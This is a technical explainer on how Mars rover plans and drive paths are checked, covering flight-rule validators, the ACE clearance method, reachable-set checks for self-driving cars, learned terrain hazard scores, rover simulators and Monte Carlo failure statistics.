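This kind of tool checks only the rules that engineers have coded. The mission's engineers report that around the time Perseverance landed in February 2021, about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules, or 7.5%, had been automated. They describe the rest of the work as "heavily manual", with each team handling its own rules, and admit that some rules were written in haste. The mission may have automated more since then, and many of the 800 rules probably do not apply to an ordinary day's plan. Even so, a plan in 2021 could have passed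 every automated check while most of the rules still depended on people.

When a plan violates a rule, the team can change the plan or request a waiver, and it records its decision. Perseverance has a program called RuleCheck to help with this reporting. Waivers are necessary because a rule written for normal conditions can forbid a sensible action in unusual ones, but a team that often uses waivers could start to treat violations as routine.

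SciBox, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), combines planning and checking. Scientists enter the observations they want, and SciBox finds times when the conditions are right, ranks the options and schedules them until the resources run out. It then produces conflict-free command sequences and reports for people to review. From 2011 it planned all the science observations of MESSENGER, a spacecraft orbiting Mercury. Over four years it scheduled about 294,000 images and more than 41 million laser measurements, and APL reported no commanding anomalies.

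This is strong evidence that automatic planning and checking can work at scale. But an orbiter is a favourable case, because engineers can predict its position and lighting far more accurately than a rover's progress through sand. Combining planning and checking also makes it more likely that both rely on the same wrong figures.

### What a pass proves

A passed check proves that the plan satisfies the coded rules, provided that the model is correct. In the rover example, the plan would fail if the model put total energy use 3% higher. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the Perseverance team was using three different power models and had not reconciled them.

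A model can also be too conservative. Perseverance's ground power model includes a large margin for idle time, so it may show too little energy for an activity that the rover could carry out. To work around this, the team marks some activities as optional, which leaves them out of the ground calculation. The rover often has enough energy for them. This recovers useful time, but the ground power check no longer covers the whole plan.

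Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong numbers, because the checker gives no sign that anything is missing. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* warns that a PDDL description may leave out constraints that people take for granted. If nobody has coded a rule against pointing a camera at the Sun, a plan that does so will pass. An experienced operator might not think to write that rule down because no colleague would propose such a plan, but a language model might propose one.

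Checkers also have to deal with rounding. In Fox and Long's example, an action must happen at exactly √2 seconds, but a plan file can only contain an approximation such as 1.41. VAL therefore accepts differences within a small tolerance. Fox and Long argue that this causes trouble only in unusual cases, since the model is also an approximation. They reject any plan that depends on two separate actions happening at exactly the same instant, because no real vehicle can guarantee that. A safer approach would be to accept a plan only if every slightly mistimed version of it also worked, but they say that this takes too much computation. Abdulaziz and Koller avoid rounding by using exact fractions, and point out that VAL can reject a valid plan if its tolerance is too large.

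The checker itself may have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the checker VAL could confuse two different facts, "P OA OB" and "P O AOB". These differ only in their spacing, which suggests that VAL joined the names together before comparing them. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried, though none of those problems had revealed the false acceptances.

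They reported the bugs and wrote a validator with a computer-checked proof that it follows their definition of a valid plan. Their version did not handle actions with durations, but Abdulaziz and Koller added support for them four years later. In tests on competition problems, the newer validator and VAL agreed on every plan. The proof does not cover the code that reads the plan file, and it cannot show that a model of a rover matches the real rover.

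### Testing the planning model

Because every result depends on the model, engineers need to test the model as well as the plans. They can run VAL on plans whose results they already know. If a plan that drives with cold motors passes, the drive action lacks a precondition. If a plan that worked on the real vehicle fails, the model may be too strict. Howey and colleagues recommend experiments like these to confirm that a PDDL description means what its writer intended. The experiments take little effort, but they reveal only the errors someone thinks to test for.

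Engineers can also describe an outcome they never want, such as the arm moving during a drive, and use a model checker to search for any plan the model allows that would produce it, rather than testing one plan. Researchers used formal verification this way in 2005. A few years earlier, others had applied model checkers to the models behind Remote Agent, NASA's experiment with planning software on board a spacecraft. However, the fault that interrupted the experiment in flight was in the software that carried out the plans. This kind of search can reveal a missing rule without anyone writing a plan that breaks it, but somebody still has to think of the bad outcome.

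Models also change as engineers correct them or add new equipment. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, present a tool that tests whether two PDDL models are functionally equivalent, meaning that they can solve the same problems for any set of objects. They prove that their method is sound and complete, and the tool took less than 43 seconds on every model they examined. An engineer who rewrites a model for clarity could use such a tool to confirm that its behaviour has not changed. The tool could also compare a model that a program has learned from examples with a trusted version. But two equivalent models can both be wrong if they omit the same rule.

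For quantities such as power, the model has to match measurements from the vehicle. Copilot, Perseverance's scheduling program on the ground, did not yet have a validated power model when the mission was preparing to land, so the team relied on a separate one. A team can compare each day's predicted charge with the measured charge and correct the model when the two diverge. This works best for activities the rover performs often. For a new activity, the team gets its first measurement only after approving the plan.

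## How can software check that a path is safe to drive?

A drive can follow every rule about energy and timing and still take the rover over a boulder. To catch that, software needs a map of the ground and a description of the vehicle's shape. Most checks use a height map, a grid that stores one ground height per cell. The software moves the vehicle's footprint (the area it covers, seen from above) along the path in small steps. At each step it estimates how the vehicle would sit on the ground and rejects the path if any position breaks a limit.

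### Tilt, clearance and wheel drop

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) lists four limits for Perseverance. The belly must stay a minimum distance above the ground, the body must not tilt too far, and the suspension joints must stay within safe angles. The fourth limits wheel drop, the difference between the highest and lowest points on which a wheel might rest. A large drop may mean a ledge or a hole. Software can also measure the distance from the vehicle's footprint to hazards people have marked on the map, such as keep-out zones.

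Tilt combines roll *φ*, the sideways lean, with pitch *θ*, the lean forwards or backwards:

cos(tilt) = cos *φ* × cos *θ*

A rover can exceed a 22-degree tilt limit even when its roll and pitch are each below 22 degrees. For example, a roll of 15 degrees and a pitch of 20 degrees give a tilt of 24.8 degrees. Engineers choose these limits and sometimes change them. Maimone and colleagues report that the team raised the rover's tolerances for tilt and slip for the climb over the rim of Jezero Crater, which began in 2024. A path that failed the check before the change could have passed afterwards.

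The steps must be short enough that the software does not miss a rock between two of them. Otsu and colleagues used 25-centimetre steps in their simulations. The software also needs a rule for map cells without data. Perseverance's software does not place a wheel on ground it has not mapped.

The simplest way to keep clear of rocks is to treat the rover as a point and enlarge every obstacle by the rover's radius. If the point stays outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole rover stays clear of the real ones. GESTALT, the navigation software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, works roughly like this. The method needs little computing power, but it does not let a rover drive over a rock that would pass safely under its body. Where rocks are close together, the enlarged obstacles merge and close off gaps that the rover could use.

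A more exact check would calculate how all six wheels settle on the ground. No simple formula gives the answer, because the wheels are linked. On each side, an arm called a rocker holds the front wheel, and a smaller arm called a bogie, which pivots on the rocker, holds the middle and rear wheels. A mechanism across the body turns one rocker down when the other turns up. A program has to start with an estimated position, measure the error and adjust until every wheel touches the ground. Rover teams run this calculation on Earth before they send drive commands, but it is too slow for the computer on the rover.

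### How ACE avoids the settling calculation

Otsu and colleagues developed Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE) at JPL so that Perseverance could check its own paths. Instead of finding the rover's exact position, ACE calculates limits that the position cannot exceed. It does this in four steps:

1. It draws a box on the map around each wheel, large enough to contain every place where that wheel could touch the ground at any permitted tilt and suspension angle.
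2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. It uses the geometry of the suspension to turn these wheel heights into ranges for the joint angles, roll, pitch and body height.
4. It compares the worst value in each range with the limit.

The third step uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Subtraction, for example, pairs the lowest value of one range with the highest of the other:

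[*a*⁻, *a*⁺] − [*b*⁻, *b*⁺] = [*a*⁻ − *b*⁺, *a*⁺ − *b*⁻]

Suppose the suspension joints on the two sides of a rover are 1.2 metres apart. The left joint could be raised by 0 to 10 centimetres and the right by 0 to 4. The right joint is then between 10 centimetres lower and 4 centimetres higher than the left. Dividing these differences by 1.2 metres and taking the inverse sine gives a roll between 4.8 degrees to the right and 1.9 degrees to the left. If both angles are within the roll limit, the rover will not roll too far wherever its wheels settle inside the boxes.

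ACE needs to check only the extreme wheel heights because each joint height rises or falls steadily with them. Three wheels with two extremes each give eight combinations per side. For clearance, ACE compares the lowest possible point of the belly with the highest ground anywhere beneath it, even if the two are not in the same place.

Checking one position takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on the type of processor Perseverance uses. A 20-metre path checked every 25 centimetres has 80 positions, so the whole check takes about a second. This time is the same on any terrain, whereas a program that works out how the wheels settle by trial and adjustment takes longer on complicated ground.

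### What the caution costs

ACE is exact on flat ground, but its ranges widen as the ground gets rougher. In one simulated drive, the upper limit on pitch reached about 10 degrees when the true pitch was about 1 degree. This typically happened when a large rock lay inside a wheel's box but the wheel never climbed it.

Otsu and colleagues compared three safety checks on 80 simulated fields of rocks: a version of GESTALT, ACE, and an exact calculation too slow for a real rover. With each check, a rover the size of Curiosity had to reach a point 20 metres away using the same path planner. Extra distance is the percentage by which each path was longer than a straight line.

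| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT version | ACE | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% of runs succeeded, 33% extra distance | At least 95% succeeded, almost no extra distance | All succeeded, almost no extra distance |
| 15% | None succeeded | At least 95% succeeded, 12% extra distance | All succeeded, almost no extra distance |
| 20% | None succeeded | Success fell sharply, 33% extra distance | All succeeded, 3% extra distance |

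When rocks covered 20% of the ground, every failure with ACE was a false alarm, because the exact check found a way through each field. Otsu and colleagues accepted these false alarms because rocks typically cover less than 15% of the ground in Jezero Crater and the rover can usually drive around denser patches.

ACE's guarantee holds only if the height map is correct. In simulations with perfect maps, the true position was always within the calculated ranges. Otsu and colleagues then drove a test rover, Athena, for 130 metres on a slope at JPL, using a map from its stereo cameras. The true values were within the ranges in 98.74% of samples. The worst errors, 3.2 degrees in pitch and 12 millimetres in clearance, came from the cameras' measurements of the ground. When the researchers added 15 millimetres to the highest ground in each box and subtracted 15 from the lowest, every sample fell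 within the ranges. But they worked out that margin from the same drive, so a rover with worse camera calibration could need a larger one.

Most of this checking has to happen on Mars. Before sending a plan, the team can check wheel positions only on ground that Perseverance has already photographed well, because orbital images are too coarse. The rover's navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.

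### Position error in a narrow corridor

An invented example shows how far a rover can drive before position error makes a safe path unsafe. Suppose a rover 2.7 metres wide has to drive through a corridor 6 metres wide. If it drives down the middle, it has 1.65 metres to spare on each side. Its position error grows by 2% of the distance driven, and the edges of the corridor may be 0.5 metres from where the map shows them. The rover is safe after a distance *d* as long as

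0.02*d* + 0.5 ≤ 1.65

which gives *d* = 57.5 metres. By then the rover must have fixed its position again, for example by matching a landmark to the map.

If the planned path lies 1 metre off centre, only 0.65 metres remain on the nearer side. The map error takes up 0.5 metres of that, so the rover can drive only 7.5 metres before it needs a new position fix. A small sideways edit, like the one rover planners made between the sand ripples in December 2025, can therefore matter a great deal.

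The rover also takes up more of the corridor's width when it turns, which a check based only on the rover's width would miss. If this rover is 3 metres long and points 10 degrees away from the corridor's direction, it takes up 3.18 metres of the width. Its spare room falls to 1.41 metres on each side, and the distance falls from 57.5 metres to 45.5 metres.

Position error is most dangerous when a hazard appears only on the map, as with keep-out zones that people drew on Earth. It matters less for rocks that the rover can see, because the rover maps them relative to itself. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that the rover's longest autonomous drive covered 699.9 metres over three days, and that uncertainty about its position limited the distance. At the example's error rate of 2%, the rover would have been up to 14 metres from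 its estimated position by the end, more than twice the width of the corridor.

Perseverance's newer software matches the rover's pictures to an orbital map. In this example, that would reset the 2% term to nearly zero but leave the 0.5-metre map error.

### Capping the probability of a collision

The corridor calculation treats 2% as the largest possible error. If it is only a typical upper value, the rover could still hit the side within 57.5 metres. A chance constraint deals with this by capping the probability of a collision:

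*P*(collision) ≤ *δ*

The team chooses the cap *δ*, and the software converts it into a safety margin. Suppose the position error follows a bell curve and the 2% figure is two standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1% of the distance driven. The rover has 1.15 metres to spare after the map error is subtracted. After a drive of 57.5 metres, that equals two standard deviations, and the probability of drifting farther than that to either side is about 4.6%. Reducing the probability to 1% requires a margin of 2.58 standard deviations, which limits the drive to about 45 metres. A cap of 0.1% limits it to about 35 metres.

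These figures apply to one point on the path, but a rover can hit something at any point. The probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the probabilities at all the points. A path with 100 checked points therefore meets a total cap of 1% if the risk at each point is at most 0.01%. This limit is usually too strict, because a rover that is a metre off course at one point is probably still about a metre off at the next, and the sum counts the same error repeatedly.

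Chance constraints can allow useful paths that a worst-case check would reject. ACE, for example, treats a rock in a wheel's box the same whether the wheel will almost certainly climb it or almost certainly miss it. Otsu and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version to reduce this caution, and cite one published by Ghosh, Otsu and Ono in 2019. But the result of a probabilistic check depends on the assumed probability distribution of errors. With a low cap on risk, it depends on the rarest errors, such as a sudden sideways slide on loose ground, which teams have the least data about.

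### Obstacles that move

A rover on Mars has no traffic to avoid. For vehicles that do, a map of current positions is not enough, because another vehicle may brake, speed up or turn. Researchers on driverless cars calculate a reachable set, which contains every state that a vehicle could be in at a given time under stated limits on its motion:

*R*(*t*) = { *x*(*t*) : *x*(0) ∈ *X*₀, *u*(*s*) ∈ *U* for all *s* from 0 to *t* }

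Here *X*₀ is the set of possible starting states, which allows for measurement errors, and *U* is the set of possible control inputs, such as braking and steering. From the reachable set the software gets the occupancy *O*(*t*), all the ground that the vehicle might cover at time *t*. A planned path is free of collisions if the car's own occupancy never overlaps anyone else's:

*O*car(*t*) ∩ *O*others(*t*) = ∅ for every *t* in the plan

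The car's own set includes sensor noise and steering errors, so the check allows for some deviation from the path.

The set of positions another vehicle could reach grows quickly. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared could be anywhere along an 8-metre stretch of road after one second. After three seconds, the stretch is 71 metres long. It begins 25 metres from the car's starting point, where full braking would stop the car, and ends at 96 metres. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, use the same acceleration limit and reduce the sets further by assuming that others obey traffic rules, such as not reversing in a lane or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver.

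Even so, a check that covered a whole journey would reject almost every path. Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore check only the next short piece of the planned path, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, usually a stop. If both avoid every occupancy set, the car may drive the first piece. Meanwhile, the software looks for another safe piece and emergency manoeuvre starting farther along the path. If it finds none in time, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre already checked.

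*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as a proof by induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified way to stop, and it only moves on to a new piece of path once that piece also has a verified way to stop. Gentler emergency braking is more comfortable, but it takes longer, so the sets grow for longer and the software rejects more paths. From 20 metres a second, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared takes five seconds to stop, compared with two and a half if it brakes twice as hard.

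Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. They aimed for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. The car carried out only safe paths, even when the researchers paired the check with a planner that ignored other traffic. Such a planner would often propose paths that lead to collisions, so this result is strong evidence that the safety came from the check.

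TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) describes tests of the software in a simulation built from test drives in Munich. The software looked three to six seconds ahead, and the university reports no loss of driving performance. An earlier version had already run on a real car. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated their verification method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

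Later projects have used the same rule with other planners. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every part of the software that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply an emergency path that is safe under worst-case assumptions. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies reachable sets to a language model's decisions. The model ranks pairs of actions, such as braking while staying in the lane. Software translates each pair into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules and calculates which states the car could reach while obeying both. If no such state exists at some point in the next few seconds, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If every pair fails, the car follows an emergency path.

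In this case the calculated set is slightly too large, because the exact one is generally too hard to compute. An empty set therefore proves that an action is unsafe, but if the set is not empty, the planner still has to find a safe path, because one may not exist.

Reachable sets cannot be used to approve a long plan in advance, because the area that other vehicles could reach within a day would leave no free ground. If a plan takes a vehicle among moving obstacles, this check has to run on board.

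### A learned first guess on the space station

Spacecraft computers are slow at finding safe paths. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network to speed up the search without letting the network make the final decision. They tested this method on 13 February 2025 on Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube-shaped robot that flies inside the station.

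Obstacles make the problem hard for an optimiser. If one safe path goes left around a box and another goes right, their average may go through the box. The researchers' optimiser, GuSTO, starts with a rough path and replaces the difficult constraints with simpler ones that are accurate near that path. It solves the simpler problem, uses the result as its new starting path and repeats. If a solution breaks a constraint, GuSTO raises the penalty, and it reports failure if the penalty passes a maximum.

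GuSTO normally begins with a straight line from start to goal, known as a cold start. For a warm start, the network predicts an initial path based on the start, the goal and the position of an obstacle. The researchers had trained it on about 13,000 paths that GuSTO had already solved. On the station, Astrobee flew each route once with each kind of start, with obstacles that existed only in the software.

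| Type of route | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 2,096 iterations, 8.3 s | 2,357 iterations, 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 634 iterations, 2.6 s | 254 iterations, 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 iterations, 14.3 s | 2,106 iterations, 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 iterations, 11.2 s | 3,065 iterations, 12.7 s |

The network reduced the number of iterations by 60% for routes with rotation and by 50% for familiar obstacles. It did not help with unfamiliar obstacles, because its first guess often went through the obstacle and GuSTO had to repair the route.

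A bad guess from the network therefore slows GuSTO down but does not loosen the constraints. Any solution GuSTO finds meets the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles, within a small numerical tolerance and only for the modelled robot and obstacles. GuSTO may fail to find a path in the time available, and it does not guarantee the best one. Banerjee and colleagues write that both starts led to the same final path. For familiar obstacles, however, their average for the quantity GuSTO tries to minimise was 32% lower with a warm start, so some runs may have ended in different solutions.

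The robot may also not be where the plan assumes. Astrobee finds its position by recognising features on the station's walls, and in areas with few features its estimate drifted even when the planned path was optimal. The team chose areas with more features, reduced rotation and prepared to abort a run and take over by remote control. The optimiser could not have corrected the drift, because it uses the same position estimate.

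### Loose sand and other hazards without a shape

A height map can show a gentle sand ripple and firm bedrock as equally easy ground. What matters is how the wheels grip, and software can measure that only once the rover is driving. Slip compares the distance the wheels should have covered with the distance the cameras show:

slip = |position from wheels − position from cameras| ÷ distance from wheels

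If the wheels turn far enough for 1 metre and the rover moves 0.7 metres in the same direction, the slip is 0.3.

Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, used Perseverance's past drives to predict slip from pictures. Their data cover about 500 sols, 45 kilometres and 43,000 images. They projected the rover's wheel tracks onto pictures taken before it drove there, which matched each patch of ground in a track with the slip measured there. High slip was rare, which made it hard to train a model to predict exact values, so they first trained it to rank patches by slip and to distinguish these patches from ground the rover had avoided, such as boulders and ripples.

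For each pixel, the model then predicts a low, a middle and a high value for slip (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). The pixel's hazard score is the middle value or the gap between high and low, whichever is larger. If the predictions for a patch of gravel are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the score is the gap, 0.08. If the predictions for an unfamiliar surface are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60, the score is again the gap, 0.58. The middle value is low for both surfaces, but the second scores much higher because its prediction is less certain.

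Chiu and colleagues tested the model on 35 sols they had kept out of the training data. When a safe and an unsafe pixel were paired at random, the model gave the unsafe one a worse score 87.4% of the time. It flagged 69.5% of the unsafe pixels, and 83.5% of the pixels it flagged were unsafe. The share of hazards it missed may be smaller than the share of pixels, because a ripple covers many pixels and flagging some of them may be enough to steer the rover away.

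These results are evidence about the ground, but they cannot prove that a path is safe. ACE's ranges follow from the rover's geometry, so they are right if the height map is right. The learned score has no such guarantee, because it depends on new ground behaving like old ground that looked similar. Perseverance's planners themselves misjudged the soil on Summerland Trail. The training data also come from ground that planners or AutoNav had chosen as safe, so the model has no examples of the worst ground, such as the soil that trapped Spirit. In the test, the label "unsafe" covered protruding rocks and the highest tenth of slip values, not places where the rover got stuck.

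Chiu and colleagues limited the damage a wrong score can do. They added the scores to a version of Perseverance's navigation software, where a bad score makes the software less likely to choose a path or rules the path out. A path with a good score still has to pass ACE. If the model misses a patch of sand, the rover is no worse off than it would be without the model, and a false alarm causes a detour or a stop. The modified software steered a test rover on Earth around boulders, with the model running on a separate computer. But the ground was mostly flat and the obstacles were large rocks, which the geometric check can also detect. The drives showed that the parts work together, but did not show whether the model would keep a rover out of sand.

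In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) give a learned score more control. They use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to score how well each pixel matches a description such as "drivable ground". They acknowledge that a camera cannot directly measure slip or how much weight the ground will bear. Their planner treats the score as a speed that is never zero, so it can still choose a route over ground with the worst possible score if the way around takes longer. Their test rover avoided stationary obstacles in all ten trials but succeeded in only two of five outdoor trials with moving ones.

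Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation*, use such a model to decide how much checking a simulated rover does. If the model classifies the terrain as flat, the rover stops looking for obstacles and drives at 2 metres a second. The researchers report a 79.5% gain in efficiency over driving cautiously all the time, with no loss of safety in their simulations. But if the model wrongly classifies terrain as flat, it turns off the check that could have caught the mistake. The model classifies the terrain once every five seconds, so the rover could drive 10 metres into a field of rocks before the next classification.

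## What can a simulation show about a plan?

A rover's planned path can avoid every rock on the map, and the drive can still fail because of an error in the commands. A turn might start before the motors are warm, or a limit left over from an earlier drive might stop the rover after a metre. Engineers look for such errors by running the commands in a simulator, which combines real parts of the vehicle, such as its software, with models of everything else. The errors a simulator can reveal depend largely on which parts are real.

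### From a scheduling model to a test rover

The Perseverance team's simulators range from a small program to a complete rover. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes four that the team used to test the Onboard Planner. On an ordinary planning day, rover planners use a fifth, SSim (Surface Simulation).

| Simulator | What is real | Errors it can reveal | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
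| plansim | The scheduling algorithm | Activities that do not fit or come in the wrong order | Faults elsewhere in the flight software |
| SSim | The flight software, compiled for an ordinary computer | Wrong commands or settings, and limits the rover would exceed on the mapped ground | Faults specific to the rover's processor, unexpected soil |
| Workstation Testset | The flight software, without flight hardware | Faults in how parts of the software work together over a whole sol | Software too slow for the rover's computer |
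| Mission System Testbed | Two rover computers, without motors | Slow software, some heating problems | Mechanisms that jam or respond late |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Mechanical and electrical faults | Effects of Martian gravity and soil |

The more realistic simulators are usually slower. Engineers try out a test in plansim before running it on something more demanding. The Workstation Testset runs six times faster than real time, and engineers can pause it and step through the software to trace a fault. But a whole sol still takes just over four hours, which is too long when the planning day lasts about six. SSim takes about 20 seconds for an average run and a couple of minutes for a three-sol weekend plan, according to *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023).

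Tests on a workstation can also miss delays. The rover's computer runs at only 133 megahertz and divides its time among many programs, so a scheduling program that responds at once on a workstation may respond too late on Mars. The team therefore ran its performance tests on the Mission System Testbed, where it also tested heating while the rover is asleep.

SSim runs on the kind of processor in an ordinary PC, so it may not reproduce a fault that depends on the rover's processor. An emulator avoids this problem by imitating the flight computer. NASA (2019) describes simulators of this kind, which run the flight software exactly as the spacecraft receives it and simulate the sensors and motors.

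Finding faults in motors and brakes takes a real rover. On sol 1108, one of Perseverance's steering motors turned about 100 degrees after its brake should have closed. Verma and colleagues' paper on the first extended mission describes how engineers then measured the brakes on a test rover, the Vehicle System Testbed. Perseverance's brakes work in pairs, and one brake could delay the other. The flight software allowed 110 milliseconds for a brake to close, which was not always enough, so the team raised the wait to 250 milliseconds. A simulator in which every brake closes on time would never have shown the problem. The test rover had not shown it in advance either, and engineers measured the delay only after seeing it in data from Mars, where the same thing had happened on six earlier drives.

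A test rover also may not be available when engineers need it, as happened during early development of the software that matches the rover's pictures to an orbital map. Later tests revealed that the software did not update the map's position relative to the rover, and that a command meant to verify files altered the stored checksum (a number used to detect damaged files). The engineers wrote patches within days, but too late for that release. *The Verification & Validation of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, which covers tests of the whole operations system before landing, likewise reports findings that appeared only in integrated, flight-like tests, after each part had passed its own tests.

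### What SSim needs to know about the rover

SSim takes the command sequences, a terrain map, the rover's position and joint angles, and the settings and files stored on board. It runs the flight software with these inputs and returns the messages the rover would produce and a record of its movements. Planners compare the result with what they intended, edit the commands and run SSim again. They do this about 60 times on an average planning day.

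The stored settings make SSim a replica of this particular rover. If the team lowered a slip limit and SSim still had the old value, a drive could finish in the simulation but stop partway on Mars. Perseverance sends its settings to Earth as a few hundred kilobytes of compressed data, and a program called NPM Direct unpacks them into several hundred thousand variables. For Curiosity, engineers had to write scripts to infer the settings from other data, which was laborious and prone to error.

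JPL and Anthropic both reported over 500,000 simulation variables for the two AI-planned drives. The rover's stored state has a similar number of variables, though they may not be the same ones. If a simulated drive assumes 10% slip, all 500,000 values describe a drive with 10% slip. The team would learn more about the risk of 50% slip from a second run at 50%, even if that run recorded only the rover's final position.

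SSim also helps engineers find bugs in the flight software. In fuzz testing, a program generates random command sequences, runs them and looks for crashes or other unexpected behaviour. Verma and colleagues report that this revealed tens of fatal bugs in the flight software before the rover could encounter them on Mars, as well as faults in SSim.

Bugs that depend on timing are hard to find by simulation. SSim is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. Planners need this to see what an edit has changed, but repeating a run cannot reveal a fault that occurs only when two processes coincide. Perseverance once rebooted during a drive because of such a fault, called a race condition. Another known bug had a small chance of stopping any drive, and it stopped several before a software update corrected it in autumn 2021.

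### Running a plan under varied conditions

Monte Carlo simulation repeats a run many times with randomly varied conditions. For a drive, engineers might vary the slip, the starting position and heading, the heights of rocks and the power the motors use. They choose a probability distribution for each quantity. For each run, they draw a value from every distribution, simulate the drive and record whether it failed.

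Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues (2020) describe a simulator of this kind for AutoNav. It can run many simulations in parallel on cloud computers and produce reports automatically. It also displays the paths AutoNav considered and why it rejected them, so engineers can investigate the cause of a failure.

Monte Carlo runs are especially useful for comparing two versions of a program. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) used them to test a learned method of ranking paths before ACE, the geometric safety check, examined them. Across several terrains, the new version needed far fewer ACE checks and succeeded at least as often as the original. A simulator's inaccuracies tend to affect both versions, so the comparison can be more reliable than either version's simulated failure rate.

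Engineers have to define failure before counting failures. Perseverance's AutoNav drives normally end with a fault called CUTOFF TIME, because the team lets the rover drive until its time runs out, so counting every fault as a failure would include good drives. If engineers counted only the loss of the rover, every drive so far would be a success, including those that stopped after a few metres.

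If *k* of *n* runs fail, the estimated failure rate is *p* = *k*/*n*. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from using a limited number of runs, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a plan fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated runs, its estimated failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. The true rate under the simulated conditions is therefore probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. Halving that range would take four times as many runs.

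### What a set of runs without failures proves

This formula doesn't work when no run fails, because it gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making the result very surprising. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

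*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen runs, this is very close to 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Too few runs to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first row applies to the two AI-planned drives, if they were independent trials with the same failure rate. The last row matches the break-even risk of 1 in 500 for losing a rover.

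If one of the 1,000 runs fails, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the team then changes the plan to prevent that failure, it has to repeat the runs before it can claim a limit of 0.3%, because the earlier runs tested a different plan. The formula also doesn't apply to the 60 or so SSim runs in a planning day, because planners keep changing the commands between runs.

At 20 seconds each, 1,500 runs would take more than eight hours on one computer, longer than the planning day. A hundred computers could finish them in five minutes, so computing time need not be the main obstacle.

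Making the runs resemble the real drive is harder. The formula assumes that conditions in the simulation occur as often as they would on Mars. Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of soil that the rover meets on 5% of drives, and this soil stops the rover half the time. The real failure rate would be at least 2.5%, even if 1,000 clean runs had put the upper limit at 0.3%. More runs would lower the calculated limit but not the real failure rate. A boulder missing from the terrain map causes the same problem, because every run uses that map.

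### Looking for rare failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to study rare failures. Suppose loose sand appears on 1% of drives and causes a failure on 10% of those. Sand then causes a failure on 0.1% of drives, so 1,000 random runs would produce one such failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

Engineers can instead put sand in 500 of the runs. They would expect about 50 failures, enough to study the causes and estimate the failure rate on sand. To get the overall rate, they multiply the 10% failure rate on sand by the 1% of drives that meet it, which gives 0.1% again, and add any failures on other ground. If the other 500 runs all succeed, the upper limit for that ground is still 0.6%, so most of the remaining uncertainty may come from those runs.

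The weighting also depends on how common sand is. If it appears on 5% of drives instead of 1%, the same simulation results imply an overall failure rate of at least 0.5%. The results on sand are still useful, because the team can judge from the map whether this drive is likely to cross any.

Engineers often combine random test cases with ones they choose. Parjan and Gaines report that its developers tested CASPER, planning software for the EO-1 and IPEX satellites, with typical, extreme and random values. Extreme values can reveal a failure quickly, but the share of extreme cases that fail does not estimate how often the vehicle will fail in normal use.

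### Where simulations and Mars differ

By sol 562, Perseverance had completed 148 of 169 planned drives. Another 15, or 9%, had ended with unexpected faults, and the remaining six had not started for reasons unrelated to driving. The planners routinely simulate their drives, so most of those 15 had probably looked acceptable in SSim. At least one of the faults involved a software bug rather than a bad prediction about the ground. The rover stopped safely, but a successful simulation does not guarantee that a drive will finish.

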